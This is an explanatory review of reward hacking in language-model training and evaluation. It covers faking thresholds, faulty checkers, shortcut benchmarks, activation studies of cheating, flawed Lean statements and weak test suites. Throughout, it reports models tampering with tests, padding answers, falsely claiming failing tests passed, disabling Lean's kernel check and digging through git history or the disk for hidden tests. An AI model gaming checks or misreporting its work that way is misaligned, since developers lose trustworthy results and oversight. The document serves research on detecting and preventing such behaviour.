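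The results on code only weakly support the claim of "no collapse above 1". At a ratio of 1.25, the coder ended at 39% and Phi-3.5-mini at 49% after 200 steps, but both were still climbing, so the runs don't show where they would have stopped. The data fit a threshold anywhere between 0.95 and 2, and a developer who set the ratio at 1.25 would have ended up with a model that missed more faulty programs than before training.

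The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and trained for 30 to 200 steps. All the logic results come from one model, and most entries in the table, including every one for code, come from a single run. Near the threshold, runs that differ only in the order of their examples can have different outcomes. Bottman and Oblomkov say they haven't tested whether the threshold holds for larger models or open-ended tasks.

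### What counts as a cost

Kleinberg and Raghavan's student has a limited number of hours, so he benefits from the time that cheating saves. GRPO doesn't penalize a model for effort. Suppose a model always succeeds when it tries to write a correct payroll function, and always passes when it stores the tested answers instead. Both methods earn a reward of 1 on every attempt, so the reward doesn't favor the fake, however many hours it would save a person. The hours in the first section's table matter only if they affect how often each method passes or how often the model tries it.

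Longer work usually passes less often because there is more to get wrong. If a model gets each line of a list right 98% of the time, independently, a 20-line list is fully correct 67% of the time and a 40-line list 45% of the time. A bluff has no lines to get wrong. Effort therefore affects training through p, and as a model becomes more accurate, its solutions pass more often even if the list is as long as before.

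Developers also limit the length of answers. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments the limit was 768 tokens, and a list that the limit cuts short can't pass the check. A task that needs a certificate longer than the limit would have p = 0, however easy each step was. Developers could also penalize length directly by subtracting a little reward for each token. If an attempt loses d more reward to this penalty than a bluff does, it beats bluffing only if pr − d > b, so a small penalty meant to keep answers short can tip a model towards bluffing.

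Training reinforces only sampled answers, so a strategy that the model rarely tries has little influence. If the model makes an honest attempt in 1% of its answers, only about 8% of groups of eight contain one, and the other groups don't affect the choice between attempting and bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov drew 512 answers per step, or 51,200 in 100 steps. A method that the model uses once in a million answers has about a 5% chance of appearing in such a run, however high its reward would be.

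Measuring the faking ratio in attempts is misleading because it mixes how often a model tries a method with how often the method works. Suppose a model tries to solve a task in 90% of its answers and succeeds half the time, and in the other 10% it uses a fake that always passes. Every hundred answers then include 45 correct ones and 10 accepted errors, which gives a faking ratio of 4.5 and makes solving look much easier than faking. But an honest try earns 0.5 on average and a fake earns 1, so training moves the model towards the fake unless its honest work improves quickly enough. The direction of training depends on how often each method succeeds when tried, and its speed depends on how often the model tries each one.

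The same distinction limits what these experiments can show about loopholes. The code models had seen both verdicts in training examples before reinforcement learning began, and a bluff took only one word, so they never had to discover how to bluff. The threshold describes which of two methods training settles on when a model already uses both.

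## Experiments that change how hard faking or solving is

Bottman and Oblomkov's code models could bluff with a single word from the start of training. Most fakes are harder, because a model must first come across a weakness in the checker and may then have to work to exploit it. If the relative difficulty of faking and solving determines what a model learns, models should fake less when faking gets harder and more when solving gets harder.

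Researchers have tested this in two settings. In training experiments, the reward changes the model, so a fake that passes becomes more common as training goes on. In tests of finished models, researchers leave a shortcut open and count how often the model takes it. The results seem to conflict. Finished models take shortcuts less often when the shortcuts are harder, but in training, a harder shortcut only took longer to learn.

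### A leaked answer that takes some arithmetic

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave a model maths problems with the correct answer leaked into the prompt, so it could earn the reward by copying. The copied answer is correct, so copying counts as faking only because the model was supposed to solve the problem. In an appendix experiment, they made copying harder by replacing the answer with an expression, such as 3×3+3 for 12, that took one, two or three steps of arithmetic to work out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on each version.

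With the plain answer in the prompt, the reward neared its maximum within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic delayed the rise, but all four versions ended with a reward near 1.0. The researchers conclude that a model will hack when the loophole is easier to find than the solution. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the leaked sum was easier than the problem in every version.

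The payoff threshold from the previous section may explain why the endpoint didn't move. Working out 3×3+3 takes more tokens than copying 12, but a model of this size gets it right nearly every time, so copying the leaked sum still earned almost the full reward. The extra arithmetic probably affected how soon the model learned to copy but hardly affected the reward for copying. The endpoint would change only if copying the leaked sum failed more often than solving the problem honestly. Suppose the model solves 30% of the problems honestly and gets each step of arithmetic right 99% of the time. A three-step sum would still pass 97% of the time, and it would take about 120 steps to bring that down to 30%.

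The harder versions did make copying easier to notice. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, checked the trained model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. It missed copying when the leaked answer was plain, but caught it when the answer needed a lot of working out. In those cases the trained model had to write out the arithmetic, which made the copying visible.

### Training against checkers with known faults

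Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, kept the task the same and changed the checker. The task uses gates, sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's action, such as sending an email. Each gate takes ten features of the request as input, including the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. The model sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. A good explanation names the features that caused the decision and no others.

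The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out the gate's decision on every one. The program can therefore find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are, and which no longer settles it if any member is missing. The program then scores an explanation by two quantities:

- precision P, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason
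- recall R, the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason it covers best

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. Late in one training run, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so it scored 0.55.

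The researchers made faulty checkers by changing one part of this exact checker. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, against each for 150 steps. In these runs, the exact checker also scored every answer, but its scores didn't affect training. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on gates it had never seen. Training on the exact score raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

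One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that names every feature always passes this test, so the model could fake a good explanation by padding it. By the end of training, this checker's average score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667, and to 0.639 in a second run. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations got slightly shorter in words, so a developer watching their length would have missed the padding. Another faulty checker rewarded recall and ignored precision, and the model padded its explanations there too. That checker's score reached 0.974, while the true score fell to 0.692.

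Unlike with the leaked sums, the model did not have to discover padding. The starting model already cited five or six features on average, so it only had to cite more.

### Auditing a checker before training

Arunkumar and colleagues wanted to predict which checkers would do harm. They wrote short explanations, controlling exactly which features each one cited. Some were faithful, some left out half of the reason, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant ones. They scored all of them with both the faulty checker and the exact one, which requires no trained model, and calculated two figures.

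The *selection error* is the chance that the faulty checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The *signed gap* is the faulty checker's average score minus the average true score. A checker is *optimistic* if its gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative. Suppose three explanations have true scores of 1, 0.55 and 0, and a checker gives them 1, 1 and 0.5. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly and ties on the third, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or 0.17. Its signed gap is +0.32.

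The table compares these figures with what happened in training. Where the researchers ran a checker twice, it gives both results.

| Checker | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training (start: 0.731) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | improved |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | little harm |
| One gate rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | little harm |
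| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | little harm |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | slightly weaker learning |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | muddled explanations |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | muddled explanations |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | padding |
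| Enough features cited | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | padding |
| Decision word only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | almost no learning |

Checkers with a low selection error did little harm, even when their scores were far from the true ones, because the training method compares answers within a group and so depends more on correct rankings than on correct scores. Among checkers that often ranked explanations wrongly, the type of failure depended on the sign of the gap. A pessimistic checker with random errors marks down good explanations at random, which wastes some of the training. An optimistic checker gives high scores to a particular kind of bad explanation, which the model can learn to produce.

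The checker that looked only at the decision word had almost no effect on the model. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so scores within nearly every group were equal, and 137 of the 150 steps didn't change the model. The audit alone can't predict this, because it depends on how often the starting model satisfies the checker, which the researchers propose measuring with a short trial run.

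The checker that used a language model to read the citations was the best test of the method. It gave the starting model's explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit it. But in the audit, the selection error was low and the gap was slightly negative, and the trained model ended at 0.865, about as good as with the exact checker. The sign of the gap can depend on which texts the audit includes, though, because this checker scored the model's own explanations too high and the audit's too low.

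The audit's main weakness is that it can find only errors that its test texts trigger. It found the padding problem because the researchers had thought of padding and written padded explanations for the test. It would miss an error like the one the word "python" triggered in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, unless one of the test texts contained the word.

The researchers also fitted a formula to the loss of quality, meaning how far a model ends below one trained on the exact score:

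loss ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps that changed the model, and β is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They conclude that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. This ratio depends on the factor u. The recall checker and the checker with 15% misreadings had nearly the same selection error, and models lost about as much quality under the recall checker (0.18) as under the other (0.19 and 0.22). But only half of the steps changed the model under the recall checker, while all of them did under the other.

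### What failed to replicate

The researchers had audited most of the checkers on a single gate before any training. The figures in the table come from a later audit, done after the first runs had finished, so for those runs the formula describes results that were already known. To test the formula on new results, they rewrote the training program for different hardware and software and ran it in eight further configurations, with Phi-3.5-mini as well as Qwen3-4B, recording their predictions before these runs.

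The same kinds of failure recurred in the new runs. The checker that tested for enough features did some damage in all ten, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. The model cited more features in every new run.

The new runs did less damage than the first ones, losing between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218. In the first repeat, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for this checker, but the researchers measured 0.084. For the checker that looked only at the decision word, it predicted 0.389 and they measured 0.033. Optimistic checkers again did more damage for a given value of s·u, by an estimated factor of 3.2, though the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

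Training more of the model's parameters, changing the numerical precision and training for longer all failed to explain the difference. As predicted, the loss depended on the starting model. It was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero, when Phi-3.5-mini began training with weaker explanations, and 0.087 when the model had more practice on good examples beforehand. A model may need some competence before a faulty checker can do it much harm. An attempt to train a model twice the size ran out of memory, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models.

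The damage was also hard to see outside the training task. On five access policies from real software, the padding model still cited almost every relevant feature, along with many irrelevant ones. Its overall score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models compared, although the differences were within the margin of error. On those policies, citing too much lowered the score less than missing something.

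### Harder shortcuts for finished models

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the shortcut while keeping the task fixed, using models that had already been trained. They gave the player in simple text games a simulated folder of files and planted shortcuts among the files, so a program could record every use of a shortcut without anyone judging the model's intentions.

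In one experiment, the models played Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word from feedback on each guess. A file contained the answer, and the researchers made the file harder to access over six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next levels, the model had to search for the file among more and more irrelevant ones, and at the hardest level it also had to decrypt the file. Each model played 30 times at each level.

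GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the shortcut less often as it became harder. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 used it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Using it at the easiest level is weak evidence of cheating, because the instructions mention the file and a model may think it is meant to open it. The prompts didn't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that some models may have looked around out of curiosity.

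Finding a shortcut takes effort only once. When the three models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, they often needed several games to find the answer file. After that, they almost always used it again, so faking in the later games took only the effort of opening a file.

The difficulty of faking or solving a task doesn't explain all of the differences between models. In a wider comparison, twelve models played the same games with the same shortcuts. In the games with a hidden answer, GPT-5.4 never looked at it, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 56.3% of its runs. Grok won 66% of its honest games and GPT-5.4 won 60%, so Grok didn't take shortcuts for lack of skill. Instructions also matter, although they don't make faking or solving any harder or easier. Five models took fewer shortcuts when the prompt forbade them, but did not stop altogether.

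### Harder honest work for finished models

Roth and colleagues also made the games harder without changing the shortcuts. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, and raised the number of discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, from three to seven. In a third puzzle they shuffled the tiles more. Most models took more shortcuts as the games got harder.

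These changes make honest work harder in different ways. Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 127 with seven. Wordle takes less work with two guesses than with six, but the model will probably lose. A rise in faking in both games suggests that models respond to a lower chance of success as well as to more work, but each model played only ten times at each setting.

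*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer office-style jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and write files, and each job contained shortcuts like those that ordinary evaluations leave open by accident. The harder version of each job had the same shortcuts but more data, more decoys, tighter limits and extra hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 actions on the standard jobs and 23 on the hard ones.

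| Model | Runs with a shortcut, standard jobs | Runs with a shortcut, hard jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, and the average over the models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rise is less certain for the two Claude models. Thaman saw them take no shortcuts on the standard jobs, but calculates that their true rate there could still be as high as 1.3%. The rise for Opus 4.5 could therefore be chance, and Thaman says that no single rise from near zero is statistically significant. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

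The two versions of a job differ in more than length. Tighter limits make honest work more likely to fail, and a model that takes more actions has more chances to find a shortcut. The written reasoning of the models that cheated mentions both effort and the risk of failure. One model justified changing how its speed was measured as "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

Thaman also tested the reverse, making shortcuts harder without changing the jobs, mostly by moving the grader's files out of the model's reach and checking its output more strictly. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the share of jobs completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

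### Failure and the moment of cheating

In all of these tests, the researchers fixed the difficulty before the run started. But a model often can't know how hard a task is until it has tried, and it may turn to a shortcut after failing several times. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this inside the open models Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B.

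The researchers had the models write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then took the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text, and subtracted the average for the stories that went well from the average for those that went badly. This gave them a direction, and they could measure how far a model's activations pointed along it at any moment. When they told a model that its program had failed the tests for the first, second or twentieth time, this measure rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten. It did not rise when they changed another number in the same sentence.

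They then gave Qwen a programming task whose tests contradicted one another, so no honest solution could pass. The model could keep trying or break its instructions by tampering with the tests. Over the ten turns before it cheated, the measure rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs where it never cheated, the measure rose by 0.2 points over the matching turns. After the model cheated, the measure fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks.

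No particular level triggered the cheating. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the measure reached the level at which cheating occurred in other runs. The size of the rise better distinguished runs with cheating from runs without it. In pairs with one run of each kind, the run with cheating had the larger rise 77% of the time.

To test whether the activations helped cause the cheating, the researchers changed them while the model worked. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced this to 39%. On another task, adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These changes to the activations were about ten times larger than their natural rise, so the natural rise probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Subtracting even more stopped the cheating, but mostly because the model no longer recognised failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly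 claimed that a failing test had passed.

At the moderate dose, the model still noticed that the tests contradicted one another, and honest work was still hopeless, but the model kept submitting honest attempts for longer. Its choice between faking and solving changed even though neither had become easier or harder, which complicates any simple explanation based on difficulty.

The other two models fit the pattern less well. In GPT-OSS, the measure was high in failed runs, whether or not the model cheated. In Gemma, it rose before cheating on one set of tasks but not on a second set, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was forbidden. Changing the activations had no effect on the second set either. The direction also included something like mood, so the researchers separated the part that resembled emotions such as desperation from the rest. Subtracting the emotional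 part reduced Qwen's cheating to 33%, while subtracting the other part reduced it only to 70%.

### Where training ends and how soon

The conflict between the two settings is smaller than it looks. A finished model's shortcut rate measures how often it finds and uses the shortcut when nothing rewards it. Training starts from a similar rate and then makes whatever passes more common, so a harder shortcut can be rare in a finished model and still take over in training.

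Training is slower when fakes are rare, because a fake is reinforced only when the model samples it. The results with leaked sums fit this explanation, since each extra step of arithmetic delayed the rise in reward but didn't change its final level.

The padding experiments also support this, but they varied the reward for faking instead of the effort. Citing every feature takes the same effort under either checker. By the end of training, the model cited fewer features if it was trained on the exact score and more if it was trained on the test for enough features, because the two checkers rewarded padding differently.

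Delaying a fake can still affect the outcome, because training runs end. A developer who stops after 100 steps may never see a fake that would have become dominant by step 1,000. The model can also get better at honest work in the meantime, so it has less to gain from faking. The leaked-answer experiment did not test this, since the model learned to use even the hardest version within the run.

How a model was trained also matters. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3 mostly learned from examples. On Thaman's standard tasks, with identical shortcuts available, V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. But how hard a task is to fake or solve clearly doesn't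 alone determine how often a model fakes it.

Making honest work harder seems able to change how a model behaves at the end of training, because it lowers the share of honest attempts that pass. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic model stayed honest on two-level proofs, but with the same reward ratio it ended up bluffing more often than not on three-level proofs.

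## Whether proofs and tests make faking fail

Proof assistants come close to making faking fail every time, however hard the honest work is, but they confirm a theorem only as somebody wrote it down. Test suites fall well short, because they accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. Researchers still often treat mathematics and programming as the two domains where a wrong answer can't earn a reward. Arunkumar and colleagues, who had to build their own exact checker for explanations, write that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact".

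### What a proof assistant guarantees

Lean is a proof assistant with its own formal language. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem in this language and then looks for a proof by any method, including automated search. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Persuasive writing makes no difference, because the kernel checks only the formal steps.

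If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. People can rely on the proof without understanding it. If the theorem is stated correctly and the kernel is sound, a fake proof can pass only by exploiting the software around the kernel.

Graders can easily block some of these exploits. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, with only a warning, so that people can build a proof in pieces. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the result, and a grader can search for both. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a subtler case from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks for models. An attacking model wrote a small program that turned off the kernel's check, and the grader accepted the proof. The attacker had read the grading program first,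 and it found only one other fake in 62 tasks. Running the finished proof through a separate copy of the kernel should block this fake too.

### Theorems that miss their author's meaning

No program can confirm that a formal theorem matches what its author had in mind, so somebody has to read it, and small slips are easy to miss. For integers, a − b + b always equals a. This is false for Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, so 3 − 5 gives 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that this kind of subtraction changed the meaning of several problems in two benchmarks. In another problem, the formal version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, without which the theorem doesn't hold. One problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but its formal version requires only the inequality.

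These errors affect training differently. A false theorem has no proof, so an honest attempt to prove it gets no reward. If a theorem leaves out half the problem, a model gets the full reward for solving the other half. Faking is easiest when a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If a translator types n < 0 instead of n > 0 for a natural number n, a model can prove the theorem in a line or two, whatever its conclusion. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the model hasn't solved the intended problem.

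*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a widely used set of competition problems in Lean could not be proved as written, because of errors such as missing brackets or a wrong library function. Other formal versions were easier than the original problems because they changed the goal or the conditions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of Lean statements drawn from research mathematics, has needed 291 corrections. Its maintainers explain that it is notoriously hard to state a problem correctly without also proving it, since writing the proof tends to expose mistakes. They regularly run AI provers on the collection and revise statements in response. These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed, so the number that remain is unknown.

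Misstatements become a bigger risk when a model writes the theorem as well as the proof. If the theorem is fixed, the model can benefit only from mistakes someone else made. A model rewarded for proving its own translations could learn to write ones that are easy to prove, and developers would need another checker to compare each translation with the original problem.

A proof assistant saves people a lot of checking. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results produced by one of its models. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and the release included a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs without a single "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean files let specialists concentrate on the formal theorems, the definitions behind them and the axioms used, instead of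 checking the arguments in all 249 pages. Specialists still have to judge whether the formal theorems match the open problems, whether the manuscript agrees with the formal proofs and whether the results are new. OpenAI says that it helped to prepare the manuscript and the Lean files and takes responsibility for their correctness.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had published its attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it wrote that it is hard to establish whether such work is correct without expert review.

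### Tests that accept wrong code

A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody chose, so passing it never proves that a program has no bugs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 585 years to test them all.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a report of a problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the developers fixed the problem and passed afterwards, and others check that the rest of the program still works. Researchers call the developers' fix the gold patch.

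Estimates of how often these tests accept wrong patches have risen as researchers have checked more thoroughly. *UTBoost* (2025) found insufficient tests in 5.2% of the tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks and rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The best system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

The models behind these patches were supposed to fix the problems, whereas Rajan measured how often a model can pass when it tries to fake. For 49 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 received the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass without solving the problem. Rajan counted a passing patch as a fake only if it behaved differently from the gold patch on some input. The model produced a fake on 11 tasks (22.4%), at about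 three cents per task attempted. One fake worked only for the exact file names in the test, and another changed its behaviour when it detected that a particular test was running.

The first version of the study reported a rate of 28.6%, which *RoboBugBench* (2026) and Arunkumar and colleagues cite as 28.5%. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as fakeable had passed only with the real fix.

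A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, faked an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs. When Rajan withheld the gold patch, the average fell to 32.0%, and 31% of the passing "fakes" were the gold patch. The model may have remembered some of these from training. But Rajan also points out that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix. Faking such a task takes at least as much work as solving it.

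A patch that differs from the gold patch can still be correct, because a problem can have several good solutions. If we count only differences on inputs that the problem report mentions, the rate is 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the 12 projects.

The tasks that were easy to fake were also easy to pass honestly. Over the three runs, Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 tasks, honestly or not, and faked 35 of them. Other systems passed 63.5% of the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 faked in its first run and 25.7% of the rest. Rajan found that most of this gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass at all, rather than widespread faking.

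The table shows how often ordinary patches that passed the tests turned out to be wrong. The first row comes from Yu and colleagues and the others from Rajan. SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and Open-SWE-Traces are collections of model-written solutions for training other models, and DeepSWE is a newer benchmark with hand-written tests. The last column is the faking ratio in attempts, calculated by assuming the remaining passing patches are correct.

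| Patches that passed the tests | Number checked | Judged wrong | Faking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top 30 systems | 11,041 | 19.8% | 4 |
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% | 14 |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% | 18 |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% | 42 |
| DeepSWE, top five models | 1,344 | 0.9% | 111 |

All the ratios are above one, but they depend heavily on how strictly the researchers defined a wrong patch. Rajan cites another audit, TestJack, that rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE. In Rajan's own rows, every verdict came from a model rather than a person. The ratios also describe models that were mostly trying to solve the tasks. In training, the important rate is how often a fake passes once a model tries it, as with the payoff threshold in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. Rajan's attacks measure that rate more closely.

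Some accepted errors in the training collections would be dangerous in real software. One SWE-smith patch removed a login service's checks for a secure connection and a valid signature. Another recognised the random numbers the test used and returned answers from a stored table. Developers had trained a coding model to imitate these solutions because they had passed the tests.

Even careful tests can give full marks to incomplete work. *Veritas* took correct patches for DeepSWE tasks and deleted one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the shortened patches still got full marks. Making these patches required a correct patch to start from, so this isn't an easy way to fake a solution. But a model that stops early on such a task can score as high as one that finishes.

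### Tests that reject correct code

Tests also fail correct programs, often because developers wrote the tests for one particular fix. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

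In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch fails unless it happens to use that name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task describes only a mathematical function that misses a root, but its tests also cover two other problems that the developers fixed at the same time.

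OpenAI picked these tasks because models struggled with them, so 59.4% overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are still 16% of all 500. Engineers had created the benchmark by reviewing 1,699 tasks and removing unfair ones. According to *RoboBugBench*, they checked only for tests that reject valid patches, not for tests that accept wrong ones.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and found both kinds of error, including tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which affected 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because their descriptions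 were ambiguous or their tests too narrow.

The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed broken tasks, by OpenAI's assessment, that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and memory can help models pass tests that are too strict. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named edit_only that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

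Overly strict tests lower the reward for honest work without necessarily lowering it for fakes. Suppose that half of a model's honest patches are correct and a fake passes 40% of the time. If the tests accept every correct patch and no wrong one, honest work passes 50% of the time and beats the fake. If the tests reject four in ten of the correct patches, honest work passes 30% of the time and training moves the model towards the fake. Strict tests may not stop a fake that copies the gold patch or stores the tested answers, because it already has the names and details they require.

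In the extreme case, the tests reject every honest solution. If seven of eight answers are honest and fail, and one fake passes, GRPO gives the fake an advantage of +0.875 and each honest answer −0.125, even if all seven are correct. Rejecting correct answers can slow learning even when the model has no fake that passes. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones.

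Training tasks have the same problem as benchmarks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks for training, by having two families of language models judge the tests and then running the ones they flagged. The audit found tests that reject correct patches in 82% of the 726 tasks that another tool, PAIChecker, had marked and in 37% of the other 1,149, or just over half of all the tasks. People checked only a sample of these verdicts.

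Tests written to block fakes can also reject correct solutions. Rajan had a model write such tests, and the gold patch failed 61.9% of those that gave a clear result. A second model judged whether each new test blocked its fake, and it was right on 31 of the 61 approvals that could be settled by running the test. In one version of the procedure, it reported that seven of eight fakeable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove some of their stronger tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on details of the gold patch.

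### Getting around hidden tests

Hidden tests should make faking much harder, because the model doesn't know which answers to hard-code. This works only if the model can't find the tests or the gold patch elsewhere. Developers usually build a task by copying a project and resetting it to just before a fix, but the project's Git history may still contain later versions, including the fix.

Some real training environments have exposed the answers to their own tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to its environments during training, across 114 collections of tasks, despite an audit beforehand. SWE-Gym exposed the real fix through the project's history. Another collection returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and a third left model solutions on a branch that the model could open. Finding the answer in such an environment takes a command or two, while writing a real fix may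 take dozens of steps.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for leaked answers when there are none to find. Eight models from five Chinese developers, along with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, each attempted 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed future versions from the history and blocked network access. The models could read files but not change them.

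Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. They typically tried to solve the task honestly first and searched the project's history when they got stuck. If they found nothing, they looked in Git's internal storage for deleted versions, then searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. On one Linux task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy. It then searched the Git history, tried to reach the internet and looked through the system's folders.

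The attempts were more common on harder tasks. The two tasks on which no model tried anything were among those with the smallest variation in reward, Gui's measure of difficulty. Gui found nothing suspicious in Claude Opus 4.8's runs, apart from a package search that any engineer might have made on a build problem. This weakens the explanation that difficulty alone causes the searching, because every model had the same tasks.

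Gui attributes the habit to training environments that leaked answers. The leaks found during the Avalon-M1 run make this plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. The counts may also be too high, because they include listing the computer's installed libraries, which a programmer might do for honest reasons. GPT models weren't compatible with the set-up, so the results don't cover them.

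When models do get around hidden tests, their scores become hard to interpret. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

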